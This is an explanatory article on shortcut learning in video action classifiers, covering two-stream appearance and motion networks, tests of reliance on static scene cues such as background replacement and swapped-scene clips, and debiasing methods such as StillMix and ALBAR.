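# Shortcut learning in video classifiers that combine appearance and motion

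## Two-stream video classifiers and what counts as a shortcut

A video classifier is a neural network that takes a short clip, scores every label on a fixed list, and predicts the label with the highest score. The labels are usually human actions, such as "golf swing" or "brushing teeth". Many of these classifiers have two parts, one for colour images of the scene and one for a record of movement. Shortcut learning can affect either part. It is a failure in which the classifier names the action correctly but relies on something that merely tends to accompany the action.

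A clip labelled "golf swing" might show a woman swinging a club on a fairway while the camera pans to follow the ball. A classifier could label it correctly by recognising the swing. If most golf clips in its training data had both grass and a camera pan, it could also use either of those. All three cues lead to the same label on this clip. But if the woman practises in a garage in front of a phone on a tripod, a classifier that relies on the grass or the pan could get the label wrong, because neither is present.

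The grass and the pan are spurious cues, which are features that occur with the label in the training data but are not part of what the label means. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and fails when the cue and the label no longer occur together. Static information is whatever a single frame shows, such as colour, texture, objects and scene. Dynamic information appears only when one compares several frames. Whether a cue is static does not determine whether it is spurious. In the golf clip, the club is static but is part of what "golf swing" means, and the pan is spurious even though it is dynamic.

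Grass is a spurious cue for golf because a golf swing on concrete is still a golf swing. This differs from the older statistical sense of "spurious", which describes a correlation with no causal link behind it. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night. The phase of the moon explains both, so changing the tide would not directly change the light. Golf and grass do have a causal link, since people who want to play golf go to a golf course. Grass also appears behind football and cricket, and the formal definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, allows one attribute to be correlated with several classes.

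### Optical flow and the 2014 network

Optical flow is an estimate of how far and in what direction each pixel moves between two frames. The displacement $\mathbf{d}_t(u,v)$ carries the point $(u,v)$ in frame $t$ to its position in frame $t+1$. It has a horizontal component $d^x_t$ and a vertical component $d^y_t$, so one pair of frames yields two greyscale images. The usual algorithms search for a smooth displacement field in which each point keeps roughly the same brightness as it moves.

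*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020), a survey of over 200 papers, describes optical flow as the apparent motion that comes from the relative motion of an observer and a scene. If the camera pans left across the fairway while a golfer swings, the flow field contains the grass's displacement to the right as well as the club's displacement, and it does not label which of them came from the golfer.

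Early video networks took a stack of raw frames as input but did only about as well as networks that took a single frame, which suggested that they were not capturing much movement. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, addressed this by computing the movement beforehand and feeding it to a separate network.

Their appearance stream is an ordinary image classifier that they first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It receives one colour frame, cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. Their motion stream receives ten consecutive flow fields. Each field has a horizontal and a vertical part, so the input is a block of 224 × 224 × 20 numbers. It contains no colour, but the outline of a moving thing can still show. They subtracted the average displacement from each field to correct roughly for camera motion. For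 each test clip, they took 25 evenly spaced frames, cut ten crops from each, and averaged each stream's class scores over all the crops.

Only then do the streams meet. If $p_{\text{app}}(c)$ is the appearance stream's score for class $c$ and $p_{\text{mot}}(c)$ the motion stream's, the combined score and the prediction are

$$S(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p_{\text{app}}(c) + p_{\text{mot}}(c)\,\right], \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_c S(c).$$

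Late fusion averages the two streams' scores for each class, though some versions weight the streams unequally. Suppose someone swings a hockey stick on a golf course, and the appearance stream gives golf 0.9 and hockey 0.1, while the motion stream gives golf 0.4 and hockey 0.6. The averages are 0.65 for golf and 0.35 for hockey, so the classifier predicts golf. The prediction is wrong because the appearance stream favors golf more strongly than the motion stream favors hockey.

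Simonyan and Zisserman tested the model on UCF101, a collection of some 13,000 YouTube clips in 101 action classes. Across the three official training/test splits, mean accuracy was 73.0% for the appearance stream alone, 83.7% for the motion stream alone, and 86.9% when the two streams' scores were averaged. Training a linear support vector machine to combine the scores instead raised accuracy to 88.0%.

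The motion stream was more accurate than the appearance stream, and their errors differed enough that combining them beat either alone. Still, the appearance stream reached 73% accuracy on a test with 101 classes, which is high for a network that cannot compare one frame with the next. That figure does not show whether the network recognized golf, for example, from the club or from the grass.

The full model did worst on hammering, and the errors on that class hint at which cues each stream used. The appearance stream confused hammering with head massage, which Simonyan and Zisserman thought might be due to the prominent faces in both classes. The motion stream confused it with brushing teeth, where a hand also moves up and down. Interpreting errors after the fact doesn't test either explanation, but the errors do show that the motion stream can rely on a cue as superficial as any in the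 appearance stream.

### Later designs

Late fusion combines the two streams' class scores, which no longer show where in the frame each stream found its evidence. *Convolutional Two-Stream Network Fusion for Video Action Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Pinz and Zisserman, 2016) illustrates the problem with brushing teeth and brushing hair. The motion stream can detect a hand moving back and forth at some position, and the appearance stream can detect whether that position contains teeth or hair. To tell the actions apart, a model has to match the two findings by position.

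Their remedy, a form of cross-stream fusion, merges the feature maps, the grids of intermediate values that each network computes on the way to its scores. It stacks the two maps so that the positions line up, giving $\mathbf{x}^{\text{cat}}$, and then applies a bank of learned filters $\mathbf{f}$ and an offset $b$:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{x}^{\text{cat}} * \mathbf{f} + b.$$

Each value in $\mathbf{y}$ is a weighted mix of appearance and motion features at one position, and a single network then computes the scores. Merging the features this way gave 85.96% accuracy on the first split of UCF101, against 85.94% for averaging the scores. The merger alone therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, though it needed only about half the parameters. The final model also merged features over time and kept a separate motion stream, whose scores it averaged in at the end. It reached 92.5% over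 the three splits, against 91.7% for a late-fused pair of the same depth. The gap was wider on HMDB51, a smaller and harder set of clips, mostly from films, where the final model reached 65.4% against 58.7%.

Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, went back to late fusion and changed the streams instead. Their two-stream I3D starts from an image network and extends its filters through time, so that a filter covering $N \times N$ pixels now covers them over $N$ frames. They trained one copy on runs of 64 colour frames and another on runs of 64 flow fields, and averaged the predictions. The appearance stream can compare frames, so it has access to dynamic as well as static information, and from I3D onwards the term "appearance stream" describes only the stream's input.

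The table gives the percentage accuracy of each stream alone and of the two averaged. The two models' UCF101 and HMDB51 rows use different splits of the data, so accuracies are best compared within a row.

| Model | Test set | Appearance stream | Motion stream | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and Zisserman | UCF101, three divisions | 73.0 | 83.7 | 86.9 |
| Simonyan and Zisserman | HMDB51, three divisions | 40.5 | 54.6 | 58.0 |
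| Carreira and Zisserman | UCF101, first division | 84.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Carreira and Zisserman | HMDB51, first division | 49.8 | 61.9 | 66.4 |
| Carreira and Zisserman | Kinetics-400 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 74.2 |

On Kinetics-400, a set of about 240,000 YouTube clips in 400 classes, the ranking reverses and the appearance stream is more accurate than the motion stream. After looking through the clips, Carreira and Zisserman suggested that the camera moves much more in Kinetics, which would make actions harder to classify from motion. They also reported that they often struggled to recognise the action from flow alone. Both remarks are plausible, but they are informal observations, not experimental results.

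Flow also became harder to use as datasets grew. Storing it for Kinetics-400 takes 4.5 terabytes, according to Zhu and colleagues, and computing it is too slow for real-time use. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) introduced SlowFast, which doesn't use flow. Its slow pathway samples one frame in 16. Its fast pathway samples eight times as many frames but has about an eighth as many channels, which limits how much spatial detail it can represent. Connections at several depths feed the fast pathway's features into the slow one. The best version reached 79.8% accuracy on Kinetics-400.

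SlowFast's inventors say it can be described as a single stream running at two frame rates, though it looks like a two-stream network in diagrams and people sometimes take it for one. Both pathways receive ordinary colour frames. The fast pathway has less capacity for static information, but its input still contains all of that information.

Video transformers drop the second pathway. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) proposed TimeSformer, a model that cuts each frame into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and relates the patches through self-attention, in which each patch gathers information from others according to how well they match. The designer decides whether a patch can draw only on patches in its own frame or also on those in other frames.

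Transformers of this sort were the dominant design by October 2025, when Zhuang, Bai and colleagues reviewed the field in *A Renaissance of Explicit Motion Information Mining from Transformers for Action Recognition* (2025). Two training methods stand out in their review. One hides parts of a video and trains the model to fill them in. The other adapts CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, to video. Neither method uses optical flow as a separate input.

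Some later classifiers still use explicit motion, but in less obvious ways. Some networks from the late 2010s use flow only during training. Developers tune the appearance stream to reproduce the motion stream's outputs, then discard the motion stream. Zhuang and colleagues build a motion calculation into the transformer itself. For each patch, their module measures the similarity to patches in a small neighbourhood of the next frame, and turns the pattern of similarities into motion features. They did this because transformers had improved less on datasets where movement decides the label. One model they cite had a relative gain of 5.1% over an older convolutional network on Kinetics-400, but only 2.8% on Something-Something v2, whose labels describe people handling everyday objects, as in "opening something". Audits of the 2014 kind of network therefore concern a design that is now mostly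 historical, but it still matters whether a model uses movement at all.

### Why training favours a shortcut

Training adjusts a network until its predictions match the labels. Nothing in this procedure favours the rule a person had in mind over any other rule that fits the labels. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions.

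At least three rules solve the original problem: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No test on pictures with the same arrangement can tell these rules apart. This is why Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by two results, success on test data from the same source as the training data and failure on data that differ systematically. If the training and test clips of golf both come from YouTube, the fairway appears in both, and a network that has learned "fairway" gets a perfect score. Collecting more clips from the same source does not help much, since they show the fairway too.

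When the grass and the swing both predict the label, a network may pick the grass partly because some features are easier to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data with a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a less reliable rival, then amplified the rival. With enough amplification, the networks relied more on the rival. The effect appeared in networks with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units and was stronger in deeper ones. Linear models showed little of it.

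A second experiment used the colours of a circle and a square as the two features, and varied the sizes of the shapes instead of amplification. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide. In golf footage, the fairway fills most of every frame, while the club is a thin line that blurs for a fraction of a second. Similarly, a camera pan displaces nearly every pixel in the motion stream's flow field, while the golfer's arms displace only a few. A video classifier may therefore rely too heavily on the fairway and the pan, but this is a small inference from the results, because Hermann and colleagues did not work with video.

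A video classifier's accuracy on a standard benchmark can reveal little about whether it uses motion. Bertasius and colleagues trained two versions of TimeSformer with the same number of parameters, one in which image patches could attend only to patches in their own frame and one in which they could attend to patches in every frame. The frame-only version scored 76.9% on Kinetics-400, close to the other version's 77.4%, but on Something-Something v2 it scored only 36.6%, compared with 58.5%. A high score on Kinetics is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything about movement. The result does not prove that the frame-only version used shortcuts on Kinetics, since a still frame can show real evidence of an action, such as a club at the top of a swing.

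### When a cue is legitimate

People, too, recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, and this is not usually considered cheating. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of images with controlled backgrounds, accordingly treats the use of a correlated feature as harmful only when the feature alone is enough to trigger the class with the object absent. The equivalent in video would be a classifier that labels an empty fairway "golf swing".

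That test is workable, but it assumes that the label refers to the swing. If a broadcaster wants to sort its archive by sport, the fairway is good evidence of the likely activity, and a classifier that ignored it would do worse. If a coach wants to count the swings in an hour of practice, the fairway doesn't help, because it is in every frame. The same cue can therefore be legitimate for one task and spurious for another, even when the model and the clips are identical. Labels in the standard datasets often leave unclear whether they refer to the movement itself or to the likely activity. Zhu and colleagues observe that a model can predict "riding a bike" once it recognises a bike, or "cricket bowling" once it recognises the pitch. The bike is at least part of what the label means, though a parked one should not be enough, while the pitch is only where bowling usually happens.

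There is a quantitative version of the same point. When a core feature and a correlated one each carry some information, even the best possible classifier may give some weight to both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure only the excess:

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

They could compute the second term because they had generated the data. For real video, nobody knows this term, and it changes with the conditions in which the classifier will be used. An auditor who finds that a model depends on grass still has to say what the label is for before calling that dependence a fault.

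Whether camera motion is a shortcut also depends on the footage and the label. In televised golf, the pan is a habit of camera operators, and the swing would be the same without it. A head-mounted camera moves with its wearer, so the picture bounces as she climbs stairs and dips as she looks down at a chopping board. This motion is direct evidence of what she is doing, and for a label such as "looking around" it is most of what there is to recognise. Stabilisation, which estimates camera motion and removes it, would remove an irrelevant cue from the golf clip but much of the evidence from the head-mounted footage.

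## Tests for reliance on scenes and objects

A classifier takes the golf-course shortcut only if fairways predict the label "golf swing" in the training data and the trained model uses them. The first condition is a property of the dataset and the second is a property of the model, so they need separate measurements.

### Bias in the datasets

Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, proposed a measure for datasets, which they call representation bias. It compares the accuracy that a classifier can reach from one kind of feature, such as scenery, with the accuracy of random guessing. For a dataset $D$ and a kind of feature $\phi$,

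$$B(D,\phi) = \log \frac{M(D,\phi)}{M_{\text{rnd}}},$$

where $M(D,\phi)$ is the best accuracy that any classifier reaches from $\phi$ alone, and $M_{\text{rnd}}$ is chance accuracy. Suppose scene features alone give 60% accuracy on a dataset with 100 equally common classes. Chance accuracy is 1%, so the ratio is 60 and the bias is $\ln 60 \approx 4.09$. Features that do no better than chance give a bias of 0. The highest possible value for 100 classes is $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$, which would require perfect accuracy.

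Since no one can test every classifier, Li, Li and Vasconcelos tested one for each kind of feature. They used three copies of an image network, trained on other researchers' datasets to recognise objects, scenes and attributes of people respectively. They kept these networks fixed and trained a linear classifier on each one's features to identify actions from single frames, then averaged its scores over 25 frames of each test clip. The procedure therefore uses only static information.

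The table gives some of their results. The last column shows the accuracy implied by the object bias, assuming the logarithm is natural.

| Dataset | Classes | Object bias | Scene bias | Implied accuracy from object features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 1.47 | 1.39 | 74% |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 3.16 | 2.92 | 47% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 | 4.09 | 76% |
| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 23% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 9% |

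Kinetics has the highest object bias, even though a classifier using object features identifies the right action in only 23% of its clips, compared with 76% in UCF101. This is because object bias is based on the ratio of accuracy to chance, and chance accuracy is much lower for Kinetics, which has 400 classes. Comparisons are therefore safest between datasets with similar numbers of classes, such as HMDB51 and Diving48.

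Li, Li and Vasconcelos built Diving48 to have little static bias. It contains about 18,000 clips of competitive dives, in classes that differ by take-off, somersaults, twists and body position. Every class shows a pool, a board and someone in a swimsuit. On this dataset, a two-stream network reached 16.8% accuracy with colour frames, 19.6% with optical flow and 20.3% with both. The accuracy of a network that processes many frames together rose from 11.5% to 27.6% when its input grew from 8 frames to 64. Longer stretches of movement help here, but later measurements inside trained networks make it less certain that the dataset tests for dynamic information.

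A high bias shows that a shortcut is available, but not that any particular model uses it. The researchers trained the classifier in the formula for this purpose, so the result does not depend on any video model trained later. UCF101 has only one class with a piano, so a piano detector is enough to identify "playing piano", but a video model might use the movement of the hands instead. A high bias also does not show that the cue is spurious, since the piano, like the golf club, is part of the action its label names. A low bias is only weak evidence that no shortcut is available, because a better classifier might extract more from the same frames.

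Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) also retrained a network on Kinetics clips with the people masked out, to test how much the surroundings reveal about the action. In their examples of parasailing and driving a tractor, the rest of the frame is enough to guess the action. Retraining again measures which cues a dataset makes available. For evidence about trained models, they give an example in which state-of-the-art networks classify a clip set on a soccer field as "shooting goal" whatever the person is doing. One clip is weak evidence, but clips like this can show whether a model relies on the scene, because the scene and the action point to different labels.

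### Replacing the background

Real clips with mismatched scenes are rare, so researchers make them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, cut the person out of every frame of a test clip and placed the cut-out on a new background. If $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the original frame, $\mathbf{m}_t$ a mask that equals 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere, and $\mathbf{z}$ the new background, the edited frame is

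$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{m}_t \odot \mathbf{x}_t + (1-\mathbf{m}_t) \odot \mathbf{z},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The same still picture $\mathbf{z}$ stands behind every frame. Some of the pictures are photographs of places, some are computer-generated paintings of places, and some are wavy stripes.

SCUBA clips, named for "static cues in the background", replace a video's original background with a different one. A golfer might be swinging in a conference room, for example, and a classifier can name the action reliably only if the golfer provides enough evidence. That evidence could be her movement, but it could also be her visor, or the club if the mask includes it.

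A second set, SCUFO, covers static cues in the foreground. Each clip repeats a single SCUBA frame. Nothing moves and the background is uninformative, so accuracy above chance must come from the person's static appearance. Li and colleagues therefore count low accuracy as good. This makes sense for labels defined by movement, but it is too strict for others, since it counts recognising a golfer frozen at the top of her swing as a fault.

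The third kind of clip contains one moving person and one motionless person. Li and colleagues cut a person out of a single frame of some other action and insert the cut-out beside the moving person in every frame of a striped SCUBA clip. In one example, somebody drives a golf ball next to a frozen tennis player. The correct label is still golf, so a classifier has to give the moving person more weight than the frozen one.

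They tested several networks that take ordinary colour frames and have no separate flow input. Swin-T, a small video transformer, scored 73.95% on the normal Kinetics-400 test clips and 41.74% on SCUBA. It scored 18.17% on SCUFO, where chance is 0.25%, and 25.25% on the clips with conflicting people. TSM, an older convolutional network, showed a similar pattern, scoring 71.13% on normal clips, 37.39% on SCUBA and 17.22% on SCUFO.

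The effect of the frozen person is easier to judge on HMDB51, where Li and colleagues compared clips with the same striped backgrounds. Adding the person lowered Swin-T's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, much less than the roughly 30 points it lost when the original backgrounds were removed. But the person still changed some predictions, despite being small, motionless and off to one side.

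Stronger models don't necessarily rely less on static cues. UniformerV2, a larger network that starts from CLIP's weights, reached 68.45% on the SCUBA version of Kinetics-400, far above Swin-T, but it also reached 43.98% on SCUFO, more than twice Swin-T's figure. Li and colleagues define contrasted accuracy as the share of clips that a model gets right in the SCUBA version and wrong in the frozen SCUFO version. UniformerV2 scored 26.97% on this measure and Swin-T scored 25.93%. Most of the larger model's advantage on SCUBA therefore came from clips that it could also classify from one frame.

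### What debiasing methods reveal

Debiasing methods change the training to weaken a shortcut. They are also useful for checking the tests themselves, because a method aimed at one cue can leave another intact. ActorCutMix and FAME both cut the foreground out of training clips and paste it onto other backgrounds. If golfers appear in kitchens and car parks during training, grass no longer helps a classifier identify golf, but the visor and the club help as much as before.

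StillMix, which Li and colleagues propose, doesn't need to separate the person from the scene. It first trains an image network to guess actions from single frames and collects the frames on which that network is most confident. It then blends these frames into clips of other actions:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \lambda\,\mathbf{x} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{biased}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a training clip, $\mathbf{z}_{\text{biased}}$ is the telltale frame repeated for the length of the clip, and $\lambda$ is a randomly drawn weight. The mixed clip keeps the label of $\mathbf{x}$. For example, a faint image of a golfer on a fairway may appear over a clip of someone climbing stairs, which makes the grass and the golfer's visor less reliable cues for golf.

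*ALBAR* (Fioresi, Dave and Shah, 2025) penalises static cues directly. During training, it repeats one frame of a clip to make a motionless copy and runs both versions through the same network. One term in the training objective rewards the right label on the moving clip, and another penalises it on the frozen copy. A third pushes the scores on the frozen copy towards equality across all classes, and a fourth stabilises training by limiting how sharply the output responds to the frozen input.

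The table shows Swin-T's results on HMDB51 after each kind of training. The ALBAR row comes from Fioresi and colleagues, and the other rows come from Li and colleagues. All figures are percentages, and higher is better except for SCUFO, where lower is better.

| Training | Normal clips | SCUBA | SCUFO | Conflicting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.92 | 43.93 | 20.46 | 36.58 |
| ActorCutMix | 74.05 | 46.79 | 22.07 | 36.97 |
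| FAME | 73.79 | 51.40 | 26.92 | 39.61 |
| StillMix | 74.82 | 51.81 | 13.39 | 47.38 |
| ALBAR | 72.81 | 53.53 | 1.50 | 48.13 |

All five are within about two points of one another on normal clips. FAME and StillMix would look equally successful on SCUBA alone, but FAME's accuracy on frozen clips rose by more than six points while StillMix's fell by seven. Some of FAME's resistance to new backgrounds therefore probably comes from relying more on how the person looks, which suggests that a model that passes a background test may rely on a different shortcut instead. FAME did worse still on UCF101, where Swin-T's accuracy on clips with conflicting people dropped from 44.65% to 28.21%.

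An older method failed even the background test, SCUBA. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019) describes training that penalises a network when its features reveal the type of scene, or when it can still name the action after the person has been removed from the clip. Networks pre-trained this way did better on three other video tasks. But when Li and colleagues adapted the method to Swin-T, accuracy on the SCUBA version of HMDB51 fell from 43.93% to 40.02%. Better transfer to a new task is therefore weak evidence that a model relies less on scenes.

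ALBAR's score of 1.50% on frozen clips may not mean that it is nearly independent of static cues. Fioresi and colleagues also trained a version with only the term that penalizes correct answers on frozen copies. It scored 0.00% on SCUFO, but they found that the network had still learned the static correlations and was using them to pick a wrong class with high confidence. Contrasted accuracy alone would have been misleading, because it rose from 27.84% to 42.29%. The problem showed on the clips with conflicting people, where accuracy fell from 36.58% to 32.77%.

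The full method removes this failure by pushing the network towards equal scores, but it still trains on the same manipulation that SCUFO tests. A network could meet the training objective by giving equal scores whenever nothing moves, and still use the visor whenever something does. The conflicting clips contain movement, so they would be harder to pass this way. ALBAR leads StillMix by less than one point on those clips, compared with almost twelve on SCUFO. ALBAR seems to reduce static bias, but by less than its SCUFO score suggests.

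Li and colleagues checked whether their tests rank methods in the same order. For Swin-T on Kinetics-400, every pair of tests had a rank correlation below 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. An audit that used only one test could easily choose the wrong model.

### Swapped scenes and mimed actions

SCUBA replaces informative scenery with a random picture, while a harsher test uses scenery that suggests a different action. *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, 2022) released HAT, a toolkit that makes such clips automatically. HAT finds the person in each frame of one clip, removes the person from a second clip, fills the hole with plausible scenery and pastes the first person in, so a golfer might appear on a basketball court.

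This design measures how often a model names the person's action (golf) and how often it names the action that belongs to the background (basketball). Chung and colleagues tested 74 publicly available models trained on Kinetics-400, including versions of SlowFast and TimeSformer. On average, the models named the person's action in 16.8% of clips and the background's action in 29.5%.

They also tested the models on clips with the person removed and nothing added. Most models kept around 70% of their original accuracy. The accuracy of one version of SlowFast fell from 76.6% to 53.5%. Unlike Weinzaepfel and Rogez's retraining, this experiment leaves the model unchanged, so it shows how well an existing model can classify clips from the surroundings alone, but not whether the surroundings decided the prediction when the person was still there.

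HAT uses "background" unusually broadly, to mean everything except the segmented human figure. When a person drinking coffee is removed, the mug stays in the scene. When the golfer is pasted onto the basketball court, she loses her club, and the court may still contain a ball. Some of the 29.5% therefore reflects objects that are part of what a label means, so the figure covers more than reliance on spurious cues.

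Chung and colleagues also found small differences between designs. One family of networks kept 67.9% of its accuracy on person-free clips with 8 input frames and 69.4% with 3. Another kept 67.5% when its frames came from the whole clip and 70.3% when they came from around one moment. These differences suggest that seeing more of the action slightly reduces reliance on scenes and objects, but every design still kept about 70% of its accuracy.

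Mimetics, the dataset that accompanied Weinzaepfel and Rogez's work, tests models without altering footage. Its 713 clips show people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions without the usual scene. For example, someone might swing an imaginary golf club in a living room. A model has to recognize the action from the person's body because there is no club or fairway in the clip.

Scores on Mimetics are low. In *Improving Video Model Transfer with Dynamic Representation Learning*, Li and Vasconcelos (2022) tested a standard 3D network, trained on Kinetics, on ten Mimetics classes. It scored 18.9%, and a version they had trained to depend less on single frames scored 26.4%. But mimed actions also differ from real ones. A person miming a golf swing may exaggerate it, and under a strict reading of the label, nobody in the clip is playing golf. A low score shows that a model depends on things beyond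 the body, but not whether those are objects, such as the club, or the scene, such as the grass.

### Video-language models

Most of these tests appeared before video-language models, which answer questions about video in text, became common. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tested several kinds of model on HAT's swapped clips and Mimetics. They included Slow-Only, a conventional classifier consisting of SlowFast's slow pathway alone. CLIP and SigLIP2, which match images to text, received only the middle frame of each clip. They also tested the video-language model InternVL3 in versions with 8 billion and 78 billion parameters.

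For a fair comparison, every model chose from five labels. On the swapped clips, these were the person's action, the background's action and three random others. The table gives each model's accuracy on Mimetics and the percentage of swapped clips on which it chose the person's or the background's action.

| Model | Person's action | Background's action | Mimetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 35.81 | 55.41 | 57.64 |
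| CLIP | 29.25 | 53.66 | 46.84 |
| SigLIP2 | 25.46 | 58.91 | 48.95 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 40.29 | 48.84 | 62.83 |
| InternVL3, 78 billion | 45.73 | 48.39 | 66.61 |

The video-language models did better than the others, but even the larger one chose the background's action slightly more often than the person's. It rarely chose one of the three random labels, so it was usually using one of the two real cues. Making InternVL3 almost ten times larger raised the share of correct answers by more than five percentage points but lowered the share of background answers by less than half a point.

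Giving InternVL3 more frames raised the first share and lowered the second, which suggests that it uses movement when enough is available. The results for CLIP and SigLIP2 are less informative on that point because neither model received any movement to use.

The absolute numbers depend heavily on how many labels the model can choose from. With all 400 Kinetics labels, Slow-Only predicted the person's action on 11.71% of swapped clips and the background's on 26.24%, and its accuracy on Mimetics was 6.31%. Offering only five labels, one of which always matches the background, makes the task easier but also makes that wrong label easier to pick. The order of the two shares is therefore more trustworthy than their sizes.

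Errors varied widely between classes. When the background came from "presenting weather forecast", CLIP predicted that label 89.09% of the time from the full list of labels and the person's action 3.64% of the time. For backgrounds from "playing clarinet", it never predicted the background's label. Weather maps appear in few other settings, while people play clarinets in many kinds of rooms. An average over 400 classes can hide the few where a model depends almost entirely on the scene, which may be the ones a user cares about.

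Zhou and colleagues then tested whether rewording the question changed GPT-4o mini's answers. Compared with a neutral question, telling the model to consider only the human reduced background answers by 4.75 points, and telling it to consider only the background increased them. They also had GPT-4.1 write and revise prompts over 20 rounds, using the results of each round as feedback. The best prompt reduced background answers by 9.85 points.

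GPT-4o mini could detect more about the person than its answers to the neutral question showed. Some of the apparent bias was a default that an instruction could override, which isn't possible with a fixed classifier. An audit that uses a single prompt therefore gives an incomplete measurement. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages should not be applied to newer ones without a fresh test.

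### Adding a cleaner stream

If colour frames carry so many static cues, an obvious remedy is to give the model a second input with fewer of them. A two-stream network with optical flow already does this. Li and Vasconcelos examined such a network with a measure they call the dynamic score. They train an imitator that processes frames one at a time and try to make its predictions match those of the video model. The score is the disagreement that remains:

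$$\gamma(f) = \min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\mathbf{x}) \,\|\, s(\mathbf{x})\big)\right].$$

Here $f$ is the video model, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible imitators, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of class probabilities is from another. A score of zero means that frame-by-frame processing reproduces the model's predictions exactly. Unlike representation bias, the score describes a particular model, although it also depends on the clips used to compute it.

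Li and Vasconcelos's two-stream network scored 0.289. Training it to be harder to imitate raised the score to 0.421 and helped its features transfer better to HMDB51 and Diving48. They concluded that a flow stream does not remove the appearance stream's static bias. This would be expected with late fusion, because the appearance stream still learns from clips full of fairways when a flow stream is added. Their evidence is indirect, though, because the score describes the whole network, not the appearance stream alone.

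Zhou and colleagues gave one copy of Slow-Only the full video and another copy the same video with everything but the person removed, then merged the two partway through. They trained and tested on 50 Kinetics classes. The original network predicted the background's action on 23.42% of swapped clips. Stacking the features of the two copies reduced this to 19.80% and raised accuracy on normal clips from 49.93% to 51.51%. A network that received only the cut-out person predicted the background's action on 2.09% of swapped clips, but its accuracy on normal clips fell to 23.46%.

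The merged network had a nearly background-free input but still made most of the same mistakes. Changing the training data had a much larger effect. Zhou and colleagues added clips of people pasted onto unrelated photographs to the training data. In a merged network that sums the two copies' features, background answers then fell from 20.36% to 7.65%, while accuracy on normal clips dropped from 52.16% to 39.72%. Once the scene stopped predicting the action, the network relied on it less and lost some of the benefit on clips where the scene did indicate the action.

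*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) trains a normal TimeSformer alongside a second stream used only for contrast. The second stream gets no proper motion information, because it either processes each frame separately or receives shuffled or frozen clips. Training pushes the features of the two streams towards statistical independence, so that the normal stream has to learn information the static one lacks. Some versions also penalise features that reveal the scene.

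They tested their baseline, an ordinary TimeSformer, on 32 Kinetics classes that other researchers had chosen because people have trouble recognising them when the frames are out of order. It scored 80.9% and kept 77.0% of that accuracy after the person was removed from the clip. The model could therefore recognise most of these actions from the surroundings, even though people needed the movement.

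With the second stream, the share of background answers on swapped clips fell from 36.3% to between 27.5% and 33.7%, depending on the version. Accuracy on normal clips fell too, to 69.5% in the version with the fewest background answers. On UCF101, background answers fell with almost no loss of accuracy. Greater independence between the two streams did not reliably reduce background answers. The version with the most independent features still gave 33.7%, the highest share of any two-stream version, so separate features do not guarantee that the normal stream has stopped using the scene.

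### Whether the editing explains the results

A golfer cut out with a hard edge and placed in front of wavy stripes looks unlike anything in the training data. That alone might lower a network's accuracy, even if the network had never used the fairway to recognize golf.

Strangeness does seem to matter. TSM scored 40.44% on SCUBA clips with photographs behind the person, 37.39% with generated paintings and 34.34% with stripes. Accuracy fell by six points from the most natural background to the least, although none of them reliably indicates the action. The full effect of the editing could be larger, because the clips with photographs also have pasted edges.

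Li and colleagues asked online workers whether the moving part of each clip showed the labelled action. By majority vote, the workers confirmed the action in 96.15% of clips from UCF101, 86.33% from HMDB51 and 85.19% from Kinetics. The editing had therefore left enough evidence for a person. But the workers only had to confirm a given label, which is much easier than choosing among 400, so their 85% is not comparable with Swin-T's 42%. People may also tolerate odd edges better than networks do.

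In a second check, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on scene features from normal clips and applied it to the edited ones. Its accuracy was between 5.6 and 52 times lower, which confirms that the original backgrounds no longer help such a classifier. The result doesn't indicate how strange the edited clips look, because any edit that ruined the image would produce the same drop.

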